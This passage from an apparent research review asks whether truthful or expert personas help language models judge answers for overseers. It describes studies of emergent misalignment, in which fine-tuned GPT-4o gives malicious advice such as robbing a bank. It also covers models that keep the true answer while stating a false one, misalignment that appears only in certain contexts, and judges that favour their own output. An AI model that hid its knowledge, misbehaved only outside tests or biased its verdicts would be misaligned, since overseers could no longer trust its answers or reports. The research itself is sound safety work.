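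Shared style may not be necessary. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, proposed that it is enough for true statements to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They trained small models on examples that each contained two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. With probability ρ both facts were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first fact which kind of example it is reading will predict the second one better. When there are very many possible answers, the average saving in bits is

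$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true from false, although it took them about 7,500 rounds of training, compared with 1,000 to memorize the facts. Context also affected a much larger model, Llama 3 8B, which was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a sentence correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones.

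The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place could count as false.

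Joshi and colleagues looked for the truthful persona in Alpaca, a small open model from 2023 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They gave it questions from TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and a model judge labeled its answers as truthful or not. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, to predict this label from Alpaca's activations before it began to answer.

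The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's predictions that are right with the share of real cases that it catches. Alpaca was untruthful about 61% of the time in a later test, and at that rate a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would have scored 46%. The probe did no better than chance when Alpaca had processed only the instruction, and improved as Alpaca processed more of the question. Something in the question therefore affected whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, but it need not have been a persona. A probe that detected more widespread myths would also do well. The probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories of question, so it was not relying on topic alone. Joshi and colleagues think the probe may have detected the style of the questions or the false assumptions in them.

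### Training on some answers and testing on others

In a more direct test, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to a random 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The answers share few facts, so learning that blood type doesn't influence personality, for example, doesn't help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate. They also fine-tuned a copy on untruthful answers. To check whether any practice at answering questions would have the same effect as training on truthful answers, they fine-tuned two more copies on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

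They graded some of the answers themselves, including answers to 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, model judge | TruthfulQA, human graders | BIG-bench, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
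| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

On TruthfulQA, training on truthful answers nearly doubled Alpaca's score, and training on untruthful answers cut it to about a quarter. Training on either kind of ordinary question did not help, so the gain did not come from general practice at answering questions. On the BIG-bench questions, the rise from 54% to 59% after truthful training is well within the margin of error of about ten points, but the fall to 31% after untruthful training is well outside it. As with prompts, it was easier to make the model worse than better.

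Because the split was random, the test questions came from the same categories as the training questions. Joshi and colleagues separately tested leaving whole groups of categories out of training, such as the 283 questions about health, law and other specialized subjects. Truthfulness on the missing categories still rose almost as much as when training included them. Training on only 20% of the questions worked as well as training on 80%, and just putting 20 examples in the prompt also helped a lot. These results are easier to explain if the examples selected a persona Alpaca already had than if Alpaca had to learn each fact from them.

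Some of the gain may have come from the model declining to answer, as most of GPT-3's gain did with the Professor Smith prompt. The main results for Alpaca cover only truthfulness, so they can't show how many of the new truthful answers were informative.

### An arithmetic world with reliable and unreliable speakers

Joshi and colleagues wanted to test whether truthful sources have to share features, which required controlling everything a model had read. They therefore trained small models from scratch on equations, each labeled with the agent who had supposedly written it. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to be the true one. For instance, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. A truthful agent used the true meaning at least 80%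 of the time with every operator, and an untruthful agent used it at most 20% of the time.

The main experiment had seven agents, A to G, and four operators. The researchers showed the model A, B and C using all four operators, but D, E, F and G using only the first three. D had been untruthful with those three, E and F had been mixed, and G had been truthful. The researchers then asked how these four agents would use the fourth operator.

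In one version of the data, A and B were truthful about every operator and C about none. The model then predicted that G would use the fourth operator truthfully and that D would not. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful about a different pair of operators, so an agent's truthfulness about one operator was weak evidence of its truthfulness about another. The model had again seen true answers for all four operators, but its predictions for the new agents followed no clear pattern. It tended to predict false answers for G, because the agent whose record most resembled G's was unreliable with the fourth operator.

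This is good evidence that a model can extend a speaker's reliability to a new subject, and that it needs a cluster of reliable speakers to do so. But the researchers chose the true meanings at random, so only the label made them true, and swapping the labels would not have changed what the model learned. It learned that A and B agree with each other and that G sounds like them. Sources that shared the same mistakes would form just as good a cluster.

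Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model identified the speaker first and computed only that speaker's answer, or computed both answers and then picked one. They trained one probe to read the true answer from the activations just before the model answered, and another to read the false one. For D, the untruthful agent, the first probe recovered the true answer 93% of the time. For G, the truthful agent, the second recovered the false answer 79% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right only 24% to 48% of the time, so the activations did not contain every possible answer.

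The toy model apparently worked out both answers and then selected the one that fit the speaker. If large models do the same, fine-tuning would only have to change the selection, which could explain why a small number of examples is enough. It would also mean that a model that answers poorly can still be capable of answering much better. However, the toy model only had to choose between two easy sums, while real questions can have many wrong answers and a right one that is much harder to find.

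### Alice, Bob and the answer the model doesn't give

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for the same separation in ordinary language models with up to 12 billion weights. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, so that a name in the prompt decided how the model answered. The training answers were correct if the name was Alice and followed a mistaken rule if it was Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern one.

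This gives a small, controlled version of the problem of the human simulator. A model that answers as Bob is simulating a worse judge, and researchers want to know whether they can still get the right answer out of it. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations while it answered as Alice, and tested them while it answered as Bob. They measured a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovered:

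$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

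The models retained almost as much information about the truth when they answered as Bob as when they answered as Alice. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 for Alice. An overseer would not have those labels for questions that people can't answer. Training on Alice's prompts avoids this problem, but the probe could then learn to track either the truth or the model's upcoming output, because the two match whenever the model answers as Alice. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. On the harder test, the best method overall recovered 92% of the gap for questions about hemispheres but only 40% for school science.

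A third possibility is that the probes read what Alice would say. Alice was always right, so the experiment couldn't separate her opinion from the truth. The models had also learned her correct answers to hard questions during fine-tuning, though the probes had not. The experiment therefore shows that a model can retain a good judge's answer while giving a bad judge's, but the good judge was in its training data. In the same line of research, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out, instead of reading activations with a probe.

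### Wrong answers that change the whole character

If truthfulness is part of a speaker's character, training a model to give wrong answers on one subject might change more than its accuracy. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and found that it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one of their controls, in which the requests presented almost identical insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared. The code suggested a programmer who would harm the user only when the requests lacked that explanation.

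*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers compared the model's activations before and after training, using a method that breaks them into millions of features. One feature responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. A reasoning model rewarded for insecure code sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

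These results support the idea that models learn different kinds of speaker from text and that fine-tuning can select one. As with Alpaca, selecting one took few examples. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on just over 100 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

But the selected character had traits other than truthfulness. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Strengthening a different feature, associated with sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. An honest, well-meaning character is therefore not necessarily accurate, and a judge needs to be accurate too.

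Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, studied a case closer to that of an overseer whose labels contain mistakes. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a recent open model, on wrong but otherwise harmless answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports. The errors ranged from mild, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, to absurd, such as having it float in the Gulf of Mexico. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. After training on math errors, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time if the errors were the mildest and over 60% of the time if they were the worst.

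After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words, but when it had to choose between options, its probabilities still favored the true ones. Like the arithmetic model and the quirky ones, it had a better answer than the one it gave. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested this by teaching the model single false facts in two ways. Some training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. Others came from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Training on the story-based answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the model also tended to believe the false fact more afterward.

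An overseer who rewards answers that the model can tell are wrong might therefore teach it to be a character who says things it doesn't believe, which is worse than simulating a mistaken human. The risk is smaller if most labels are right. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took 75%. However, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before their tests detected any misalignment.

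The two studies have conflicting results on which errors do the most harm. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. This may be partly because the models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grading counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

It is also uncertain how well "persona" describes what changes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports strong evidence that the term fits. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. By contrast, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep different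 characters apart. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

The form of the training data matters as well. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did. If the same holds for good characters, training a model on experts' answers might improve its judgment more than training it on more expert writing.

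A selected character can also appear only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good behavior seemed fine in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned coding. The coding context worked much like Bob's name. A truthful persona could be just as conditional, so a model might answer truthfully on questions that look like its training data and revert to ordinary human errors elsewhere.

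### Truth or the usual style of true answers

TruthfulQA's true answers are worded differently from its false ones, a weakness that bears directly on the Alpaca results. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six facts about each answer's wording, such as its length, how much it hedged and how many negations it contained. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on the answers alone, and it reached 83% accuracy.

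Some of this is unavoidable in a test about myths, since the right response to a myth is often "no". But a model can learn to say "no" without learning to tell what is true. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions and answers with the style reversed, so that false answers hedged and denied while true ones were short, positive statements. They used these to test classifiers that had learned from TruthfulQA to tell true answers from false ones based on the activations of various language models. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it on a version of TruthfulQA without the most revealing pairs raised this to 45.0%. On questions with a natural style, both versions scored a little over 60%.

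Alpaca wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two, so it couldn't have used these clues in the same way. But fine-tuning on TruthfulQA's true answers could have taught it to deny, hedge and qualify, which would raise its score on the remaining questions. Joshi and colleagues noticed that "no" is often the correct answer, and they added the BIG-bench questions partly for this reason. Alpaca improved only slightly on those questions, as expected if much of its improvement on TruthfulQA came from such habits. Holding out whole categories doesn't rule this out, because the same people wrote all of them in the same style. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO doesn't rule it out either, because those questions would not have taught Alpaca to deny myths. A better test would fine-tune a model on TruthfulQA, then ask it questions where the myth is the denial and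 the truth is a plain "yes".

Some evidence from newer models suggests that training can produce real gains in truthfulness. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a two-option version of the test in January 2025 and reports that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. It attributes the difference largely to developers' training, which it says gives models a "truthful orientation". This evidence is indirect, because that training includes much more than truthful answers and the two-option test still contains the clues that Namjoo and colleagues found. The results also suggest that current assistants have less to gain than Alpaca did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was probably already close to human performance on the new version, whereas Alpaca started at 39% on the original.

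### Where truthful text runs out

If the truthful persona works as Joshi and colleagues propose, a model could simulate a better judge than the average source. It would learn which speakers tend to be right and answer as they do, even on subjects where most people are wrong. The arithmetic model did something like this when it extended G's reliability to a new operator.

But the model had seen A and B use that operator correctly. Joshi and colleagues say their hypothesis implies that a model could not generalize to contexts where its training data contain no truthful statements. They also define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, so a perfectly truthful persona would repeat the experts' shared errors. The experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues have the same problem. Their "true" answer is the one that appears most often in training, so such a model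 would classify a false belief as true if nearly everyone held it.

For the SmartVault, a truthful persona could therefore help detect camera tampering that only a minority of people understand, but not tampering that no human has described.

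## Models told to judge as experts

In most of the experiments so far, the model given the persona answered the questions. An overseer has to judge someone else's answers, and a persona might help more with that. Telling a model it is a dietitian can't teach it nutrition, but it might make the model give more weight to whether a diet is safe and less to whether the answer is long and friendly. The most direct test is therefore to give the persona to the model that judges.

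### GPT-4 as a dietitian and a psychologist

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared the verdicts of GPT-4, a 2023 model, with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The dietitians averaged about ten years of experience and the psychologists about 15. The researchers wrote 25 instructions in each field, on topics such as food allergies, managing a disease through diet, anxiety and depression. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 both responded to every instruction, and the experts and GPT-4 chose the better of the two responses.

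The persona was a single added sentence, such as "You are also a clinical psychologist." The rest of the prompt, which asked for the best output "from a human perspective", stayed the same. GPT-4 therefore had to judge as a psychologist and also predict what people in general would like. It gave its verdict before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't improve the verdict.

For each instruction, the experts and GPT-4 also answered two narrower questions, such as which response was more accurate or easier to understand. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts, in percent.

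| Question | Dietitians, no persona | Dietitians, expert persona | Psychologists, no persona | Psychologists, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64 | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 56 | 67 | 80 | 80 |
| Professional standards | 80 | 80 | 64 | 73 |
| Educational value | 55 | 45 | 60 | 70 |
| Personalization | 56 | 44 | 67 | 67 |
| Clarity | 55 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay raters per field through a crowdsourcing site and asked them which response was better overall. Without a persona, GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters 80% of the time in both fields. With the expert persona, agreement fell to 76%. So the persona moved GPT-4 toward the experts and away from laypeople, as one would hope.

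GPT-4's agreement moved by only four points, which is one instruction out of 25, so one changed verdict in each field could account for the entire result. If experts and laypeople preferred different responses to an instruction, and GPT-4 switched from one to the other, its agreement would rise by four points with one group and fall by four with the other. It is mildly encouraging that the two fields moved in the same direction, but that would happen by chance about half the time.

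The results on the narrower questions don't strengthen the case. Agreement rose on four of the ten comparisons, fell on three and stayed the same on three, and the average fell slightly in both fields. Each figure is based on only about ten questions, so a ten-point change is about one verdict. The largest change, a 30-point drop on clarity in mental health, is about three verdicts.

That drop has a plausible explanation. The psychologists liked responses that were, as one put it, "short, sweet, and to the point", partly because too much information can worry an anxious reader. In its explanations, GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the persona made it favor technical language even more. If so, this is another case of a model sounding like an expert without judging better.

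GPT-4 also missed problems that alarmed the experts. One psychologist called a response harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to advice that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4's explanations often just repeated details from the response it had chosen.

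The experts agreed with each other 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, which makes GPT-4's 68% and 64% look fairly close. They may be further apart than they look. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers compared one GPT-4 verdict per instruction with one verdict for the whole group. If so, the benchmark should be how often an individual expert agrees with the group, which is higher than how often two individuals agree with each other. If each expert sides with the majority with probability q, two experts agree with probability

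$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If this is 0.75, q is about 0.85, and if it is 0.72, q is about 0.83. By that standard, GPT-4 with its persona was still 17 to 19 points below a typical expert.

I would put more weight on GPT-4's results without a persona than on the persona's effect. It agreed with lay raters on 40 of the 50 instructions and with experts on 31. With so few instructions, this difference is only suggestive, and the very small p-value that Szymanski and colleagues report presumably counts each rater's vote separately. But the difference fits their explanation that developers trained GPT-4 largely on laypeople's preferences. On exam questions, an expert label may do little because the model already attempts the expert's answer. Here the default judge seems to have been closer to a layperson, so the label had room to help, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

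### Grading with an answer key

An experiment with thousands of verdicts can detect much smaller effects. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open models as judges of answers to math, science and general reasoning questions. Two other models had written the answers, and each judge marked 64,824 of them as correct or incorrect. In one version the judge had to reply within ten tokens, and in the other it could reason at length first.

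Five of the judges also used six personas: a highly critical academic reviewer, a supportive teacher, an industry professional, an evaluator who cared only about logic, a safety auditor looking for unsupported claims, and a judge of how helpful the answer was. Most of these describe a grading style more than a field of expertise. The table shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts that were right, with the range from the worst persona to the best.

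| Judge | Quick verdict, no persona | Quick verdict, six personas | With reasoning, no persona | With reasoning, six personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 89.3 to 89.4 | 87.9 | 87.8 to 88.2 |
| Phi-4 | 89.6 | 89.3 to 89.9 | 87.2 | 85.9 to 87.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6 | 88.4 to 89.7 | 87.8 | 87.7 to 88.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2 | 86.7 to 87.8 | 87.6 | 75.7 to 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 76.6 to 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.3 to 84.5 |

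The choice of persona hardly mattered for the two best judges. When they gave quick verdicts, Phi-4's accuracy varied by 0.55 points across the six personas and Qwen3-14B's by 0.08. Weaker judges could lose much more accuracy. The supportive teacher persona lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.2 points, and the critical reviewer persona lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9 points when that model reasoned first.

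These losses look like a shift in strictness. The teacher prompt calls for partial credit and no heavy penalties for minor errors, so Llama probably accepted wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. The reviewer prompt calls for penalizing missing steps, although the main prompt told every judge to look only at the final answer. A model that followed the reviewer prompt would reject some correct answers because the instructions were bad for this task, which isn't quite the same as judging badly. Medical personas had a similar effect in the previous triage experiments, where they made models recommend emergency care more often.

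Only Qwen3-4B improved consistently. All six personas improved its quick verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. But the lenient teacher helped it as much as the logician and more than the strict reviewer, so the content of the persona can't explain the gain. Perhaps any extra instruction made this model a little more careful. The gain also disappeared when the model reasoned first.

The bigger limitation is that every judge saw the correct answer. Each judge compared the student's answer with this reference, so there was no missing knowledge for a persona to draw out. It isn't surprising that a competent judge would do this in much the same way whatever its persona. The experiment is good evidence that strong judges can resist distracting personas, but much weaker evidence about whether a persona can improve judgment when there is no reference answer, which is the situation an overseer needs help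 with. Laddha and colleagues leave judging without a reference answer to future work.

### Search results and nightclub designers

Judges of search engines rate how relevant a document is to a query, usually without an answer key, and researchers use the ratings to compare search systems. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas bring a model's ratings closer to those of human assessors.

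The researchers used 54 mostly short, factual queries from one collection and 86 longer, more open-ended ones from another. Their baseline was a standard prompt for rating relevance. They then added a line telling the model whom it was acting as, using personas from two large public collections. Some personas were experts in the query's subject, and others were deliberately mismatched. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one expert was a sociology professor studying education, and one mismatched persona was a designer of fashionable nightclub interiors.

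They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows how much each kind of persona changed agreement with the human assessors, averaged over the two persona collections.

| Model | Factual queries, expert | Factual queries, mismatched | Open-ended queries, expert | Open-ended queries, mismatched |
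|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.01 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.02 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

Expert personas did not reliably improve the models' judgments. Two of the larger models improved slightly on factual queries but not on open-ended ones, and the mismatched persona helped one of them more than the expert persona did. GPT-4o got worse with every persona the researchers tried, including that of a professional search quality rater.

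The expert persona usually did at least as well as the nightclub designer, and much better with the smallest Qwen model. But compared with using no persona, the expert mostly lowered performance too, only by less than the designer did. Comparing only the two personas could therefore have suggested that expertise helps, the same problem as in the early impersonation experiments.

Two features of the experiment could have hidden a real benefit. First, to save money, the researchers had GPT-4o condense each document into a summary of about 80 tokens, and every judge read the summary. An expert's advantage may lie in noticing details that a summary drops. Second, the researchers scored the judges against ratings from human assessors, who weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each query. A simulated sociologist who recognized a bad source that the assessors had accepted would have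 lost points for it.

### How well models imitate particular people

Perhaps the expert personas failed because the models don't know how experts judge. This is hard to test because few experts have rated the same things in large numbers. Surveys provide far more data about other groups, which researchers can use to check whether a model can reproduce the judgments of the people it is told to be. This comparison differs from fidelity as Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined it, which compares a model's accuracy with the expertise its persona describes and doesn't require data from real people.

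Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 sets of human responses, including moral dilemmas, opinion surveys, economic choices and ratings of jokes, from participants in more than 130 countries. They asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each option. Let P be the group's actual distribution of answers, Q the model's prediction, and U an equal share for every option. If d adds up the differences between two distributions, option by option, the score is

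$$S = 100 \times \frac{d(P,U) - d(P,Q)}{d(P,U)}$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and most of the 45 models scored below 20. Scores rose steadily with model size, so current models would probably do better. But these results don't support the assumption that a model can imitate any group just because it was trained on a lot of that group's writing.

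The effect of assistant training depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of base and assistant models, the assistant was better than its base model by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. This advantage shrank as people became more divided, and on the most divisive questions the assistant was worse. On questions with two options, the two models did equally well when people split about 76 to 24.

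For example, suppose a model predicts that 80% of people will choose the first option. If 95% do, the prediction scores 67. If only 60% do, it scores −100, because an even split would have been closer. Assistant training rewards a model for finding one good answer and committing to it. This suits questions with a consensus but makes predictions overconfident on other questions. Hu and colleagues estimate that the resulting loss of variety lowered assistants' scores by 1.7 points on average, while other effects of the training, probably including better instruction-following, raised them by 6.5.

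The researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but had the assistants write out percentages, because each type of model did best with a different method. Some of the difference between their results may therefore come from the format.

The loss of variety matters most to an overseer on questions that divide experts. The dietitians and psychologists disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons. A model that imitates "a psychologist" by giving one confident verdict hides this disagreement, and a developer who trains on that verdict would unknowingly take a side in a professional dispute.

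Naming a specific group made the simulations worse. When the prompt described people of a certain age, education, religion or political view, the average score of each of the five leading models fell 1.3 to 4.6 points from its score for the general population. The fall was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smaller for education (2.6) and gender (1.2). The researchers chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so this is close to a worst case, but simulating a group would also be most useful on those questions.

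In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested demographic personas on models acting as judges. They asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale, with or without a profile in the prompt, such as a Black woman or a man with a college degree. They compared the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings of real annotators from that group.

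Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. They helped five of the 12 assistant models, made no difference to two and hurt five, and the average effect was about zero. This fits the first section's suggestion that a persona might do more for a base model. But the base models gained partly because they rated comments as too offensive by default, and almost any profile lowered their ratings, whichever group it described.

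The average for assistant models hides opposite effects for different groups. Without a profile, the judges were already closest to White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved assistant models slightly closer to White annotators and to men, and further from Black and Asian annotators and from women. A profile with a graduate degree, the nearest thing here to an expert label, also moved them further from annotators with graduate degrees.

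The ratings of offensiveness suggest that the assistants were imitating a stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 higher than the average annotator, while assistants playing a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 higher than average, but assistants playing a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The human figures are noisy because each text had only about six ratings. Even so, a model that reproduces people's reputation better than their actual judgments could easily stereotype experts too. Its simulated psychologist might favor clinical vocabulary when real psychologists prefer plain words, and GPT-4's verdicts on clarity closely resemble this pattern.

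Larger assistant models matched the annotators better but were no better at adjusting to a profile. The correlation between size and the benefit of a profile was 0.016 across all 23 models. Occhipinti and colleagues explain that a judge can misread the text, which makes its judgments wrong for every group, or misread how one group differs from the rest. Better models make fewer mistakes in reading the text. If this carries over to expertise, a stronger model will judge better with or without an expert label, and the label won't become more useful.

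Some of these failures may come from asking in the wrong way. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 144 moral scenarios with a representative American sample and 38 moral beliefs from surveys in 32 countries. Asking a model for the proportion of people who would give each response, or for a standard deviation, recovered the range of human answers better than common methods did. Models also did better on scenarios that people found clear. Asking what share of dietitians would prefer each response, instead of telling the model to be a dietitian, would be an easy improvement to an expert prompt.

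Dillion and colleagues also found that models could predict fairly well how much people would disagree, but were poor at estimating their own error. A simulated panel of experts might therefore be useful for predicting when real experts would be divided, but much less useful for finding out when the simulation is wrong.

### A better model instead of a better persona

Changing the model improves agreement with experts far more than any of these personas did. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes AI research projects and used model judges to score its proposals. To check the judges, they had three human experts score 72 proposals for qualities such as importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. Five models scored the same proposals.

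The smallest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, reached 0.59, slightly above the 0.57 between the experts themselves. The five models ranked in the same order at judging proposals as at writing them.

It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-6 Astra judges research better than an expert. With 72 proposals, a difference of 0.02 is noise. The comparison may also favor the model in the same way as the one with GPT-4. Averaging three experts' scores cancels some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than any one of them. If the 0.59 is a correlation with that average, the right comparison is with a fourth expert who agrees with each of the others as well as they agree among themselves. With r as the correlation between two experts, the fourth expert's correlation with the average would be

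$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1 + 2r)/3}} = \frac{0.57}{\sqrt{2.14/3}} \approx 0.67$$

Correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of the scores. A judge who added a point to every proposal's score would have the same correlation with the experts. GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 proposals in the sample, using six systems, so if it overrates its own work, it could have overrated all of them equally without changing the correlation.

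In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output even when a human's work was better. A model judge may therefore rank AI-written proposals much as experts would but still make the wrong choice when one of the options is its own.

Bias toward its own style is a serious weakness in an overseer. Much of what it judges will come from the same model or a close relative, and training on its verdicts would reward whatever it favors in that style. Telling the model to judge as an expert is unlikely to fix this, since the simulated expert would presumably have the same bias.

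Skill at judging also varies by task and doesn't rise evenly with capability. In *SLMJURY*, Phi-4 was the best of 16 judges at checking answers against a key but only ninth at rating whole conversations, which Laddha and colleagues measured by agreement with two much larger models. A version of Phi-4 trained to reason before answering came first at rating conversations. Room to reason also helped a lot on some tasks, raising Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge from 71.4% to 94.6% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. On the math questions, however, most judges did at least as well with quick verdicts.

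### Agreement with experts and being right

All of these experiments except *SLMJURY* score a judge by how well it matches people. This is a reasonable shortcut when the judge is much worse than the experts, because most of its disagreements with them will be its own mistakes, but the shortcut becomes unreliable as the judge gets better.

Suppose experts judge 100 answers as right or wrong, and 80 of their verdicts are correct. A judge that is always correct would agree with the experts on only 80 answers, so it would score lower on agreement than a judge that copies all 100 verdicts, including the 20 mistakes. This is the direct translator's problem from the SmartVault example, with experts in place of the people who label the scenes.

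A judge's accuracy can also be very uncertain even when its agreement with experts is known. A judge that agrees with these experts 68% of the time, as GPT-4 did with the dietitians, disagrees with them on 32 of 100 answers. If those 32 include all 20 of the experts' mistakes, the judge is correct on 88 answers and is more accurate than the experts. If they include none of the mistakes, the judge is correct on only 48, slightly fewer than random guessing would average. An increase in agreement from 64% to 68% could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in accuracy.

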